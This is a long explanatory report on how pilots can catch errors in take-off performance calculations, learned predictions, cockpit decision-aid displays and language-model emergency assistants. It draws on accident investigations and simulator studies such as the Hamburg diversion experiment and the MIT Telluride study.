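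The last check used green dot speed, the most efficient speed with the flaps and wheels up, which depends mainly on weight. The flight management system had calculated it from the correct weight and showed 265 knots, but the flight bag showed 225. Procedure allowed a difference of 2 knots. The captain hesitated, then said "yes". Both numbers ended in 5, which may have hidden the difference. The check was well designed. The 100-tonne error changed the speed by 40 knots, so a tolerance of 2 knots would let through an error of only about 5 tonnes.

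The aircraft carried two electronic flight bags, but the second was a spare. If the captain had entered the weight from the original source on the spare, the pilots would have had two rotation speeds to compare, 145 and 161 knots. The relief captain sometimes did this kind of calculation out of personal habit, but he could not reach the second device that night.

The first officer had noticed that the assumed temperature of 74 °C looked high. The correct figure was 43 °C. He meant to look into it, but became busy and trusted the later checks to find any mistake. Adding checks can weaken each one, because every pilot has a reason to think someone else will catch the error.

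The pilots' experience was also of little help in spotting the error. The investigators examined 87 flights the four pilots on board had made in the previous two months. The take-off speeds varied by more than 50 knots, and all four pilots had seen figures very close to the wrong ones when flying the same type of aircraft. They flew several types at widely different weights, and the operating pilots said the figures had become "just numbers".

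### Belfast: a temperature in the wrong computer

On 21 July 2017, a Boeing 737 took off from Belfast for Corfu and hit an approach light 29 metres beyond the end of the runway. The AAIB's *Air Accident Report* (2019) found that an outside air temperature of −52 °C had been entered into the flight management computer instead of 16 °C. According to *B738, Belfast International UK, 2017*, a summary of the investigation, −52 °C was the temperature expected at the top of the climb. The pilot had probably typed it into the wrong field.

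The Aviation Safety Network explains that a jet engine's fan can turn more slowly in cold air and still give its rated thrust. The computer set a fan speed suited to extreme cold, which gave too little thrust on a mild afternoon. The crew had also chosen reduced thrust, using a correctly calculated assumed temperature of 48 °C, which lowered the thrust further.

The pilots could have caught this error by comparing the temperature in the flight management computer with the weather report or the aircraft's own thermometer. Comparing the fan speeds in the two computers would also have worked if both displayed one, but according to the summary, neither the flight management software nor the flight bags made the error easy to detect. Repeating the tablet calculation would not have exposed the error, because the assumed temperature was right.

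A newer version of the 737's flight management software compares the temperatures itself, and the AAIB's *C-FWGH Safety Recommendation Document* recommends that the FAA require this version on all 737s that can use it.

### Watching the take-off itself

All three crews had one more source of evidence, which was how quickly the aircraft gained speed. The Melbourne figures show how much it could have told them. With the correct settings, the aircraft would have reached 161 knots after 2,065 metres. It actually took 2,496 metres to reach 145 knots. If acceleration is constant and there is no wind, it equals the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

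a = v² / 2d

This gives about 1.66 metres per second squared for the correct settings and 1.11 for the actual take-off, or two-thirds of the proper rate. The aircraft had used about 1,060 metres of runway when it passed 100 knots, instead of about 710. Nearly 2,500 metres remained, ample room to stop.

But nobody had given the crew a distance or an acceleration to compare the take-off with. They judged by feel, and it felt like any heavy A340's take-off. Feel is unreliable because reduced thrust changes the acceleration from one flight to the next. The same aircraft had accelerated faster on an earlier flight at 324 tonnes than on another at 267 tonnes.

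At Belfast, the AAIB found that the crew did not recognise the low acceleration in time, but according to the summary, inadequate acceleration was detected before V1 and the crew did not intervene. If the summary is right, noticing the problem was not enough to make the crew act. Rejecting a take-off at high speed is dangerous, and a pilot who only senses that the aircraft is accelerating slowly has little to justify it. A stated minimum acceleration at a given speed would make the decision easier.

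The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A06-07* (2026) traces two decades of attempts to provide a monitor for this. The Board asked for one in 2006, after Halifax. Canada's transport department agreed with the aim but said it couldn't require a system that did not exist. There was still no certified system in March 2026, when the Board closed the file and judged the remaining risk to be low. It credited better calculation tools and procedures, but said these had not eliminated some risks, including wrong data entry. In July 2025, EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) had proposed requiring monitors on certain large aeroplanes. Industry groups were writing a technical standard, planned for publication in September 2026.

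The risk per flight may fairly be called "low", given how many flights there are. But the Australian Transport Safety Bureau cites research that found at least one serious event a year over 20 years, counting only investigated or reported events.

### When there is no formula to redo

A pilot with enough time could recalculate take-off speeds from the aircraft's flight manual, but couldn't recalculate a learned prediction that way. For example, a model trained on an airline's past flights might predict 2,300 kg of fuel on landing. If both pilots run it on their own tablets with the same inputs, they should get the same figure whether it is right or wrong. The model also can't cite a page for its figure, as an assistant that answers from a manual can.

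Of the existing checks, checking the inputs transfers best to a learned model. A model given 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 would be as wrong as the flight bag was, and having two pilots enter the weight separately would catch the mistake just as well. Pilots can check a few figures this way, such as the weight, the fuel on board and the destination, but not hundreds of wind values. If a model takes those in too, the airline needs software to compare them with their source.

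The crew also needs to know whether the case resembles the training data. Developers can state the range of weights, temperatures and airports that the data covered, and the software can flag anything outside it. This check would flag a ground temperature of −52 °C at Belfast in July. But 262.9 tonnes is an ordinary weight for an A340, as is 240 tonnes for a 747, so the check would have caught only one of the three errors in the table. It can also miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a heavy aircraft, a strong crosswind and a route new to the airline.

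A simple model can put bounds on the answer. If the aircraft with 4,100 kg of fuel has 45 minutes left to fly and burns between 2,000 and 2,800 kg an hour, it will use between 1,500 and 2,100 kg and land with between 2,000 and 2,600 kg. A prediction of 2,300 kg is therefore plausible, while 3,000 kg is almost certainly wrong. But the bounds are wide enough that a prediction of 2,500 kg would pass the check even if the aircraft will actually land with 2,050 kg.

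The learned model's answer may also be right when it falls outside the bounds. If controllers usually delayed evening arrivals at this airport in its training data, the model might predict 1,500 kg, allowing another 800 kg for 20 minutes of circling that the simple model leaves out. A crew that rejected every answer outside the bounds would lose the predictions that justify having the learned model. The crew should ask the controller about delays before deciding, and plan on the lower figure until it knows.

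The model's past accuracy shows how much weight to give an answer that passes these tests. The airline can measure that accuracy by comparing each prediction with the fuel left after landing, but a good overall record may include few flights in some conditions. If the model has made no large error in 10,000 flights, the airline can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of large errors is below about 0.03 per cent. If only 30 of those flights landed on snow, the rate on snow could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. A confidence figure on the display has to be based on the same record, so it will be least reliable for conditions with few flights.

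The record also loses some of its value whenever the developer retrains the model. The UK guidance on flight bags already calls for non-regression testing after a software revision, which means rerunning old cases to check that the answers have not become worse. Engineers can often tell which answers a change to a formula will affect, but retraining a model can change any of them. The airline should therefore rerun all the past cases, including some that it has kept from the developer.

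Sometimes all four methods leave the crew without an answer. Suppose a learned model uses data from aircraft that have just landed to predict that an airliner will need 1,900 metres to stop on a 2,500-metre runway covered in slush. The crew confirms the weight and the wind, and the developer's data include slush. A simple calculation gives a stopping distance between 1,500 metres with good braking and 3,200 metres with very poor braking, so the aircraft could stop in time or overrun the runway. The model has a record of only a few dozen similar landings. The crew will find out whether the prediction was right only after touchdown, when it may be too late to take off again. In that case the pilots should use the approved landing-distance figures for the reported runway condition, even if that means diverting to another airport.

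## Designing a display that lets pilots check the answer

When pilots can't redo a calculation, what they can check depends largely on what the display shows. Designers can show a recommendation alone, add a rationale (the reasons for it), or add a confidence level. They can also use forward support, which gives pilots information while they are still deciding instead of a finished recommendation. Pilots ask for reasons, but experiments offer little evidence that reasons help them reject wrong advice. The evidence is better for confidence levels that change. Forward support is promising but less proven than its supporters suggest.

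### One diversion on four displays

An airliner is about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closes the airport. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put pilots in this situation in a simulator. The figures here are invented. The aircraft has 5,300 kg of fuel and burns 2,400 kg an hour. Hanover, the usual alternative to Hamburg, is 60 minutes away, and Berlin is 50. Hanover is filling up because many other aircraft bound for Hamburg are now heading there, but the computer has no information about other traffic.

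| Design | What the crew sees | What the crew can check from the display |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "Divert to Hanover" | Nothing |
| Recommendation with rationale | "Divert to Hanover: 2,900 kg on landing, dry runway, good rail link to Hamburg" | The fuel figure, by subtraction, but not whether another airport is better |
| Recommendation with confidence level | "Divert to Hanover: 90 per cent" | Nothing on this flight, though the airline can compare such figures with past results |
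| Forward support | A table of nearby airports with fuel on landing, runway and weather, visible since the cruise began and with possible problems marked | Each airport against the others, such as 2,900 kg at Hanover and 3,300 kg at Berlin |

None of these displays shows the traffic at Hanover. Forward support may still make the crew more likely to think of it, because the pilots have to work out what matters before they choose. A pilot who starts from "Divert to Hanover" may only look for a reason to refuse, and every reason on the screen favors Hanover.

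The figure of 90 per cent is also ambiguous, and a crew would act differently depending on what it meant. It could be the chance that Hanover is the best airport, that its runway will be open, or that the aircraft will land at the first attempt.

### NASA's planner: more trust and less checking

NASA developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner for a ground operator who would help several aircraft with reduced crews, a job that does not yet exist. The planner scores the runways within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft in trouble and recommends one. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* reports a 2016 experiment by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues in which 12 airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flying hours, played this operator. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure and had to find a landing place for six aircraft in each, a total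 of 36 decisions.

The planner had three versions, each giving more explanation than the last. The basic version gave the airport, runway, type of approach and distance. The second added a probability, such as a 55 per cent chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. The third also gave reasons, based on conditions on the route, the approach and the runway. In all three versions, pilots could open the information behind the recommendation and have the planner assess other runways.

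Pilots' trust, measured on a seven-item questionnaire, rose as the planner explained more, but they checked its recommendations less. They opened the airport's weather broadcast or approach chart for 62 to 65 per cent of recommendations with the basic version, and for 28 to 44 per cent with the other two. Nearly all of this drop came when the planner added the probability, and adding reasons made no clear difference.

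The pilots used the probability to decide when to look for alternatives. When the planner rated the landing as low-risk, they explored other airports for 37 or 38 per cent of aircraft, compared with 74 per cent when they saw no probability. For high-risk aircraft, they explored alternatives about three-quarters of the time, whatever the display showed. Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots believed the planner's estimate of the risk but did not believe it had found the best option.

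This looks like a sensible use of attention only if the probability is right. The planner always recommended the airport it had calculated to be best, so the experiment could not show whether pilots would have rejected a bad recommendation. If a pilot checks 30 per cent of recommendations instead of 65 per cent, twice as many wrong ones go unchecked (70 per cent instead of 35).

The paper's abstract also reports that pilots agreed with the planner more often when it explained more, but the statistical test found no significant effect. Agreement was between 73 and 95 per cent throughout, which left little room for a display to raise it.

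Afterwards, the pilots complained most about menus. To evaluate a recommendation properly, they had to open one menu for the weather and another for the approach chart, then do the same for each alternative. They wanted the weather always visible and the chart to appear with the recommendation. One pilot proposed what he thought was a better method for the planner, but it was effectively the one the planner already used. The written reasons had evidently not made that clear to him.

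### Confidence that changes with the case

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and the two stalls need largely opposite responses. A pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but pulls back on the controls for a tail stall, so anyone who starts with the wrong response has to notice quickly and reverse it.

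Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated figure for its confidence. Pilots who saw the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

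The result is 20 years old, and the neural networks of that time were far simpler than today's, but the advantage of a changing figure doesn't depend on the technology. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100. A fixed display shows 80 per cent every time. A changing display shows 96 per cent in 75 of the cases, of which 72 are right, and 32 per cent in the other 25, of which 8 are right. Both displays are accurate on average. But a pilot who has time to check 25 answers can use the changing display to pick the doubtful ones, which include 17 of the 20 mistakes. With the fixed display, the pilot can only pick at random and will check about five of the mistakes.

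Forecasters measure this difference with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the stated probability p matches how often the answers are right, each case contributes p(1 − p) on average:

Fixed display: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

Changing display: 0.75 × (0.96 × 0.04) + 0.25 × (0.32 × 0.68) ≈ 0.083

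A lower score is better. A developer who reports only that a system is "80 per cent accurate" gives pilots the fixed display.

These benefits disappear if the aid shows high confidence in wrong answers, because pilots will then check those answers least. More recent experiments with other people have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence levels helped people follow an AI system when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, while visual explanations helped only slightly. But in the fact-checking experiments described earlier, people relied too much on the AI once they saw its verdicts and confidence scores. An airline therefore can't assume that a confidence figure will help its own pilots, even if the figure is accurate.

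### More detail and about the same trust

The German Aerospace Centre is developing an AI advisory system for crews. Its first versions rated airports for emergency landings. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, extended it to ordinary flights, where it would monitor conditions along the route and at the destination. The system sorts its messages into information, notifications and warnings.

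Eighteen Airbus pilots, with about 4,400 flying hours on average, tried a prototype in an Airbus cockpit simulator. All of them saw a timeline of events ahead and a page of nearby airports. Nine could also open two pages of detail, one showing the source of a message and the system's confidence in it, and the other showing the weather, runway and other facts behind an airport's rating. Each pilot flew one scenario in which the crosswind at Munich rose above the airline's limit and another in which snow was likely to close both runways there. The AI did not exist yet, so Ternus wrote the messages by hand with help from pilots and an engineer.

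The extra pages made little measurable difference to trust. In the second scenario, pilots who had them averaged 3.43 out of 5 on one trust scale, compared with 3.26 for those who didn't, and 4.67 out of 7 on another, compared with 4.37. On one direct question about trust, both groups averaged 3.78 out of 5. The groups differed significantly on only one trust question, which was whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately. In the second scenario, pilots with the extra pages averaged 3.78 on this question and those without averaged 2.67. The thesis compares the groups on so many questions that one or two such differences could arise by chance.

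Nine pilots per group is also too few to rule out a useful effect. A study of that size can reliably detect only a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations or larger, which is roughly 0.6 points on the first of the two scales, and the observed gap was 0.17 points.

The pilots' actions and comments in the simulator are more useful to a designer than the scores. Several pilots who had the page showing a message's source forgot that they could open it by tapping the message, and used it only after a reminder. Three wanted to tap the named source and go straight to the original report. Pilots without the page asked where the weather information came from, and one wanted to know whether the messages were based on evidence. Both groups asked for a time on each piece of information.

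They were less sure about the confidence scale. Several thought they would need experience with the system before they could judge what a given level meant. Two scenarios were too few to provide that experience. This may explain why the scale made less of an impression than the updated figure did in the icing experiment, where pilots flew 28 approaches.

Ternus measured trust with questionnaires and interviews. The pilots said what they would do about each message, but the study did not test whether the extra pages helped them reject a false message.

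### Following the recommendation to Hanover

In the Hamburg experiment, the researchers knew what was wrong with the recommendation and could count how many pilots followed it. The experiment grew out of an earlier paper by members of the same team, *Resilience through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023), which treats a diversion as a process that starts long before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, pilots monitor the weather and nearby airports and keep a backup plan ready. The paper therefore proposed an aid that gives small hints about problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, without recommending any airport. "Appropriation" means that pilots make the tool their own by adapting it to their goals.

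For the 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues built four versions of a tablet aid, used alongside a simulated Airbus A320. All four had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flying time and fuel on arrival for each. The plain version showed only these and was available only after the emergency began. The second version also ranked the airports and recommended up to three. As its rationale, it marked in yellow or red any criterion that an airport barely met or failed. The third, called continuous support, showed similar marks from normal flight onwards but made no recommendation. The fourth offered continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

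A hand-tuned formula, with no machine learning, ranked the airports. It added up scores for so many criteria that pilots would still have found it hard to trace why one airport ranked first.

Thirty-two pilots from four German airlines took part, eight with each version. All but two were first officers, and half had flown 2,500 hours or less. The closure of Hamburg was the last of three scenarios. In the first two, nearly everyone chose the airport that the aid favoured. The researchers told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, which did not include other traffic. They counted a pilot as over-reliant for choosing Hanover without considering the traffic.

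| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved over the plain table after an engine failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | — |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Pilots did best with the plain table at Hamburg. Adding recommendations made them more likely to overlook the traffic, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. The two versions with continuous support fell in between, and their difference from the plain table could easily be due to chance.

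Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support lets a system show recommendations with less over-reliance. Their results suggest this but do not establish it, because they compared each AI version only with the plain table and not with the other AI versions. Under the same test, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between recommendations alone (6 of 8) and the combined version (3 of 8) about one time in six (p ≈ 0.16).

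The pilots' accounts make the explanation more convincing. Only two pilots who used the recommendations-only version thought about traffic at Hanover, and both had first set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. The order seems to matter, because a pilot who already has an airport in mind can treat the recommendation as a second opinion.

The marks also misled pilots who saw no recommendation. Berlin had a slightly wet runway, which the aid marked in red. Pilots with the plain table noticed the wet runway, said it was not critical and moved on. Many who saw it in red also judged it harmless but found the colour hard to ignore. One said the colour was why he had looked at Hanover.

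All three AI versions saved time after the engine failure in the first scenario, although the evidence for recommendations alone was weaker. In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, though this difference is also uncertain (p = 0.07). Many pilots with the combined version had already picked out Casablanca during the cruise, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who first saw Casablanca in the recommendation had to check it before using it. At Hamburg, where nobody was in a hurry, pilots took about equally long with each version.

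Continuous support helps less when pilots' earlier preparation no longer fits the situation. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, and then had to reassess the airports. Before Hamburg closed, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but after the closure they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

The pilots flew alone, with no colleague who might have asked about the traffic. A two-pilot crew would probably do better, but two pilots who start from the same recommendation may overlook the same thing.

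### What the pilots wanted to know about the numbers

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main value of the aid was a quick overview of a lot of information, which the plain table also provided. Seventeen pilots liked or wanted recommendations, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

Only three pilots asked why the AI had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted its criteria. Seventeen asked what exactly went into the evaluations, such as whether the flying time included the approach and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. The reserve is 30 minutes of fuel that a crew should not plan to use, or about 1,200 kg for the aircraft in the example. If the 2,900 kg shown for Hanover includes the reserve, the crew can use 1,700 kg for delays before reaching it, but if the computer has already subtracted the reserve, they can use all 2,900 kg. A pilot who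 guesses wrong is off by half an hour of flying, and an explanation of the AI's method would not reveal the error.

Pilots could also edit the criteria and watch the ranking change. Some relaxed a limit they thought too strict, saw their preferred airport rise to the top and took this as confirmation. This is a poor check, because they had adjusted the criteria until the system recommended the airport they already preferred. Another pilot reconsidered his choice when no change he made got his preferred airport recommended. Designers could encourage this kind of rethinking by showing pilots which limit they had to relax, and by how much, to get the recommendation they wanted.

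### Do explanations raise justified trust?

Designers often want explanations because they fear that pilots will reject good advice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, argues that pilots could not follow how a complex AI system reaches its answers however much theory they were taught, so the system has to explain itself. It also argues that pilots will reject the system's advice unless they come to trust it. The Hamburg result shows that pilots can also accept advice too readily.

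Trust is justified if it leads pilots to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Neither a questionnaire nor an overall acceptance rate can show whether it does, as the earlier hypothetical example of Pilots A and B illustrated. The four experiments with pilots tested this to different extents.

| Study | Pilots | What the display added | Stated trust | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
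| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 | Updated confidence | Closer estimates of the aid's accuracy | Measured indirectly: fewer stalls and more reversals of a response that wasn't working |
| Sadler and colleagues | 12 | A probability, then reasons | Rose | Not tested |
| Ternus | 18 | Sources, confidence and airport details | No clear difference, except on one question | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 | Recommendations, continuous support or both | Views from interviews, no trust score | Measured: 6, 4 and 3 of 8 followed the flawed option, against 1 of 8 with the plain table |

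Results from the NASA planner therefore give some support to the claim that explanations raise trust, but none of these four studies supports the claim that they raise justified trust. The only clear improvement in what pilots did came from a changing confidence figure. In the Hamburg experiment, six of eight pilots followed a flawed recommendation although its rationale was on the screen. No group saw the recommendation without the rationale, so this result doesn't show that the rationale made things worse.

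The reasons given for choosing Hanover were also true: it was the usual alternative, and conditions there were good. A pilot who checked each one would have found nothing wrong, because the error was a missing fact. As in the maze experiments described earlier, an explanation helps people catch only the errors they can see in it.

All four studies predate 2025 and none used a language model, so they are outdated as a guide to today's technology. Their findings about how pilots divide their attention may stay relevant for longer. Later studies with pilots addressed other questions. The 2025 F-16 study showed every participant a confidence score, so its results can't isolate the score's effect. The German Aerospace Centre's trial in autumn 2025 compared having an assistant with having none. A design team choosing between two displays for a current system should therefore run its own comparison.

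### Requirements a design team can test

EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* contains 165 requirements in eight areas, ranging from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Design teams have applied them to three prototypes, including one for negotiating a new destination with the crew when the weather worsens or an airport closes. The requirements also cover topics that a regulator's would not, such as staff competence and well-being. They are meant to use language that designers can work with, to fit the equipment and the task, and to be verifiable from the system's performance.

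The requirement "The display shall be transparent" would fail the last of these conditions, because two engineers could disagree about whether a screen meets it. The more specific requirements below follow from the experiments above and the accidents in the previous section. Their numbers are starting points for a team to adjust.

| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The pilot can reach the source of any figure, and its time, with one action | Ask pilots for the original weather report during a busy approach. Count the taps, and count the pilots who don't know where to start |
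| The inputs appear beside the result | Enter a weight that is 100 tonnes too low and count how many pilots notice before they use the answer |
| Every figure has one clear meaning | Ask pilots whether the fuel shown includes the final reserve. At least 19 out of 20 should answer correctly |
| The display marks normal ranges, and reserves red for values that should change a decision | Mark a harmless value in red and see whether pilots avoid that airport |
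| The display names important factors that the system ignores | Repeat the Hamburg scenario with the line "Other traffic: not considered" |
| The pilot can see the alternatives and ask about an airport the system did not list | Leave the best airport off the list and count how many pilots find it |
| A changed answer attracts attention | Change the recommendation while the pilot is on the radio and time the response |
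| Stated confidence matches results | Compare the figures with what happened in several hundred recorded cases |

Some of these requirements conflict. Six of the pilots in the Hamburg experiment found the full table overwhelming, and adding inputs, sources and times to every figure would make it worse. The team can keep in view the few inputs that would change the answer most, such as weight and fuel, and put the rest behind one tap. The control for showing the rest has to be obvious, or pilots will forget it, as they did in the Airbus simulator.

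Alerts that draw pilots' attention can also distract them. In that simulator, pilots missed new messages when only a small number on an icon changed, but several found the pop-up windows distracting. A team should therefore test whether pilots notice a change and whether the alert interrupts something more important.

Confidence figures for diversions are hard to test against results because most diversions have no single right answer. The team should attach each figure to an event that someone can observe. For example, NASA's planner gave the chance of landing at the first attempt, which an airline can compare with how often crews had to go around. The team needs about 385 answers marked 90 per cent to show that such answers are right between 87 and 93 per cent of the time. Diversions are too rare to supply that many quickly, so the team will have to replay recorded flights, including some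 from the conditions in which the system has the least experience.

Meeting each requirement separately does not show that the whole display works, so the team also needs a final test with both right and wrong answers. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an emergency medicine study that could serve as a model. Each of the 35 participants worked through 12 patient cases: three without AI, three with information from the AI, and six with information and recommendations, some of which were deliberately wrong. The researchers told participants beforehand that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. A flight version could use 12 diversions in the same way.

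A study in which each pilot sees one wrong recommendation needs roughly 25 to 30 pilots in each group to detect a fall in wrong acceptances from 75 to 37.5 per cent. That was the difference at Hamburg between recommendations alone and the combined version.

One group should use a plain table with the same data and no AI. Without that group, the Hamburg experiment would have made the combined version look safest. If the AI display saves no time and pilots using it accept more wrong answers than pilots using the table, the airline should install the table.

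## Testing language-model assistants in emergencies

Developers often propose language-model assistants for emergencies, because a crew facing a warning light may have to search hundreds of pages for the right procedure. But an emergency also leaves the crew little time to check the assistant's answer. Researchers have tried such assistants with pilots in simulators and in a real jet, but the results published so far do not show that pilots handle emergencies better with them. In the most detailed study, two pilots crashed after a language model gave them the wrong flap setting.

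### From a warning light to an answer

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) built one at Stanford University for a flight simulator and describe it in *LeRAAT*.

Before the flight, the software converts the aircraft's manuals to plain text and cuts the text into short, overlapping pieces. An embedding model then turns each piece into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for pieces with similar meanings. During the flight, a pilot's question or a master warning starts a search. The software turns the situation into a list of numbers and retrieves the ten pieces whose lists are closest to it. It adds the aircraft's current data and warning messages, and the weather and runways at nearby airports. A language model (OpenAI's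 GPT-4o in this version) uses all of this to write a short answer.

A common measure of closeness between two lists, **a** and **b**, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a question about uneven fuel tanks scores 0.84 against the procedure for a fuel imbalance and 0.82 against the one for a fuel leak. The fuel imbalance procedure ranks higher because its wording is closer to the question, but the aircraft may still have a leak.

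Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in a simulated Airbus A320neo. In one scenario, fuel became unbalanced between the wings on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The assistant identified a possible leak and ranked diversion airports by runway length, weather and distance. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the approach to Seattle, and the assistant advised the crew to continue and land. All three pilots valued the ranking of airports. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situations faster, but this evidence is anecdotal because only three pilots took part.

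The pilots also wanted the assistant to have NOTAMs, the notices that warn of closed runways. Without them, it could rank an airport with a closed runway first. A call to the controller would expose that error, because the controller has other sources.

### Where false statements enter

The search can find the wrong passage, such as the procedure for a fuel imbalance when the problem is a leak. On many airliners, crews correct an imbalance by feeding both engines from the fuller side. If a leak caused the imbalance, this can send good fuel out through the leak as well. The search can also find only part of the right passage. The Cessna 172S handbook, as Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) quote it in *AeroCopilotBench*, lists the steps for restoring electrical power after a fire under a heading that allows them only if the fire is out. If the software splits the text between the heading and the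 steps, the assistant may retrieve the steps without the condition. Overlapping pieces make this less likely, but a long list can still be separated from its heading.

Passages from the manuals for different variants of an aircraft can also be hard for a search to tell apart. The same procedure for two variants may differ only in one speed or one switch, so the embedding model gives the two passages almost identical lists of numbers. The safest remedy is to leave the other variants' manuals out of the database.

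The language model may leave out a step or add one from its general training, even when it has the right passage. The table compares these errors by what a pilot would find on the page the assistant cites.

| Error | Example | What the cited page shows | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | Steps for an imbalance when fuel is leaking | The same steps as the answer | Comparing the page's conditions with the instruments |
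| Wrong variant | A speed for a heavier version | The same speed as the answer | Comparing the model or serial number on the page with the aircraft's |
| Invented step | Some flap for a take-off that needs none | No such step | Reading the page |
| Missing step | A battery left on during an electrical fire | One step more than the answer | Comparing the page and the answer line by line |

A link to the source therefore helps with only two of the four errors unless the pilot also checks that the page fits the aircraft and the fault. In the other two, the answer matches the page, but the page is for the wrong aircraft or fault.

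Giving a language model better documents reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) compared engine-fault reports for light aircraft that a language model wrote with and without a list of known failures and their effects. With the list, the reports covered 71 per cent of the relevant causes and effects, up from 34 per cent, but the rate of false statements fell by only 19.7 per cent. Most of the remaining false statements cited sensors that the preceding analysis had not flagged. Software could detect these errors by comparing the report with the analysis.

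A reader can't recognise these errors from the writing, because to a language model "set the flaps to the take-off position" is as likely a sentence as "leave the flaps up", and it can word either with the same confidence. Schlichting and colleagues point out that false statements are hard to identify without a separate way to check them.

### The MIT simulator study

In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested two kinds of assistant in scenarios modelled on real accidents. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs. The 23 volunteers, mostly private pilots, each flew a simulated Beech G36, a single-engined light aircraft, alone and without the autopilot.

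The flights began at Telluride, a high airport in the mountains of Colorado. The researchers set the temperature to 39 °C and loaded the aircraft to its maximum weight. Hot air is thinner, so the aircraft performed as it normally would at about 14,000 feet. Pilots had unlimited time to plan and could read the aircraft's 419-page handbook.

The researchers gave some pilots, chosen at random, a language-model assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It could search the aircraft's manuals, runway and airspace information, and material from instructional YouTube videos. Pilots could type or speak questions to it, which the researchers encouraged but did not require.

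The other pilots had LISA (Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive), which uses fixed rules and machine learning to compare the aircraft's instrument readings with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It gives short alerts as speech and text without being asked. On one flight it warned against the chosen runway, reminded the pilot to set the propeller and flaps, and gave a speed for the climb.

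In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. It turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the pilot could see this only on the tachometer. Pilots passed by rejecting the take-off. Everyone with the language model took off, lost control and crashed. Eighty per cent of those with LISA passed.

In the second scenario, the engine worked normally, but a wind from the east made it tempting to take off towards a canyon with no way out. The handbook required pilots to leave the flaps up in these conditions, although a little flap helps most training aircraft to take off. The pilots had two attempts to reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with four of the 11 (36 per cent) with the language model.

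Nine of those 11 pilots did not use the language model in the second scenario, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to frustration and lost trust after the first. The other two received wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed. The assistant could search the handbook, which gave the correct setting, but the model apparently applied what is true of most training aircraft. According to Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), which presents the work of one of LISA's developers, some pilots trusted the assistant's confident wrong answers because its other answers seemed knowledgeable.

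Pilots choose a take-off flap setting on the ground, where they can take as long as they need to check it. These two pilots had the handbook in the planning room. The assistant simply confirmed what they expected, but displaying the handbook's take-off page would have given them a reason to doubt its answer.

### What the MIT results can support

The sample was small, but the differences between the groups were too large for chance to explain easily. Arnold and colleagues report only on pilots who agreed to fly, and their figure of 80 per cent would fit eight pilots out of ten. If so, chance would produce a gap as large as the first scenario's about once in 4,500 experiments, and one as large as the second's about once in 260.

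It is harder to tell which feature of LISA made the difference. LISA monitored the engine speed, whereas the paper describes no link between the language model and the instruments. A pilot who had not noticed the low reading had no reason to ask about it. The first scenario therefore shows the weakness of an assistant that waits for questions, whether or not it uses a language model. LeRAAT can start automatically when a master warning appears, but low engine speed alone might not trigger one. A simple alarm set at 2,650 revolutions per minute would have detected the problem without any AI.

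The choice of scenarios may also have given LISA an advantage. LISA draws on reports from US accident investigators, and the researchers based both scenarios on such reports. They do not say whether they removed those two reports from LISA's archive. A fairer test would use accidents that LISA had never processed. LISA's developers also have a commercial interest in the result, since Scientia reports that they are turning it into a product line called "First Officer".

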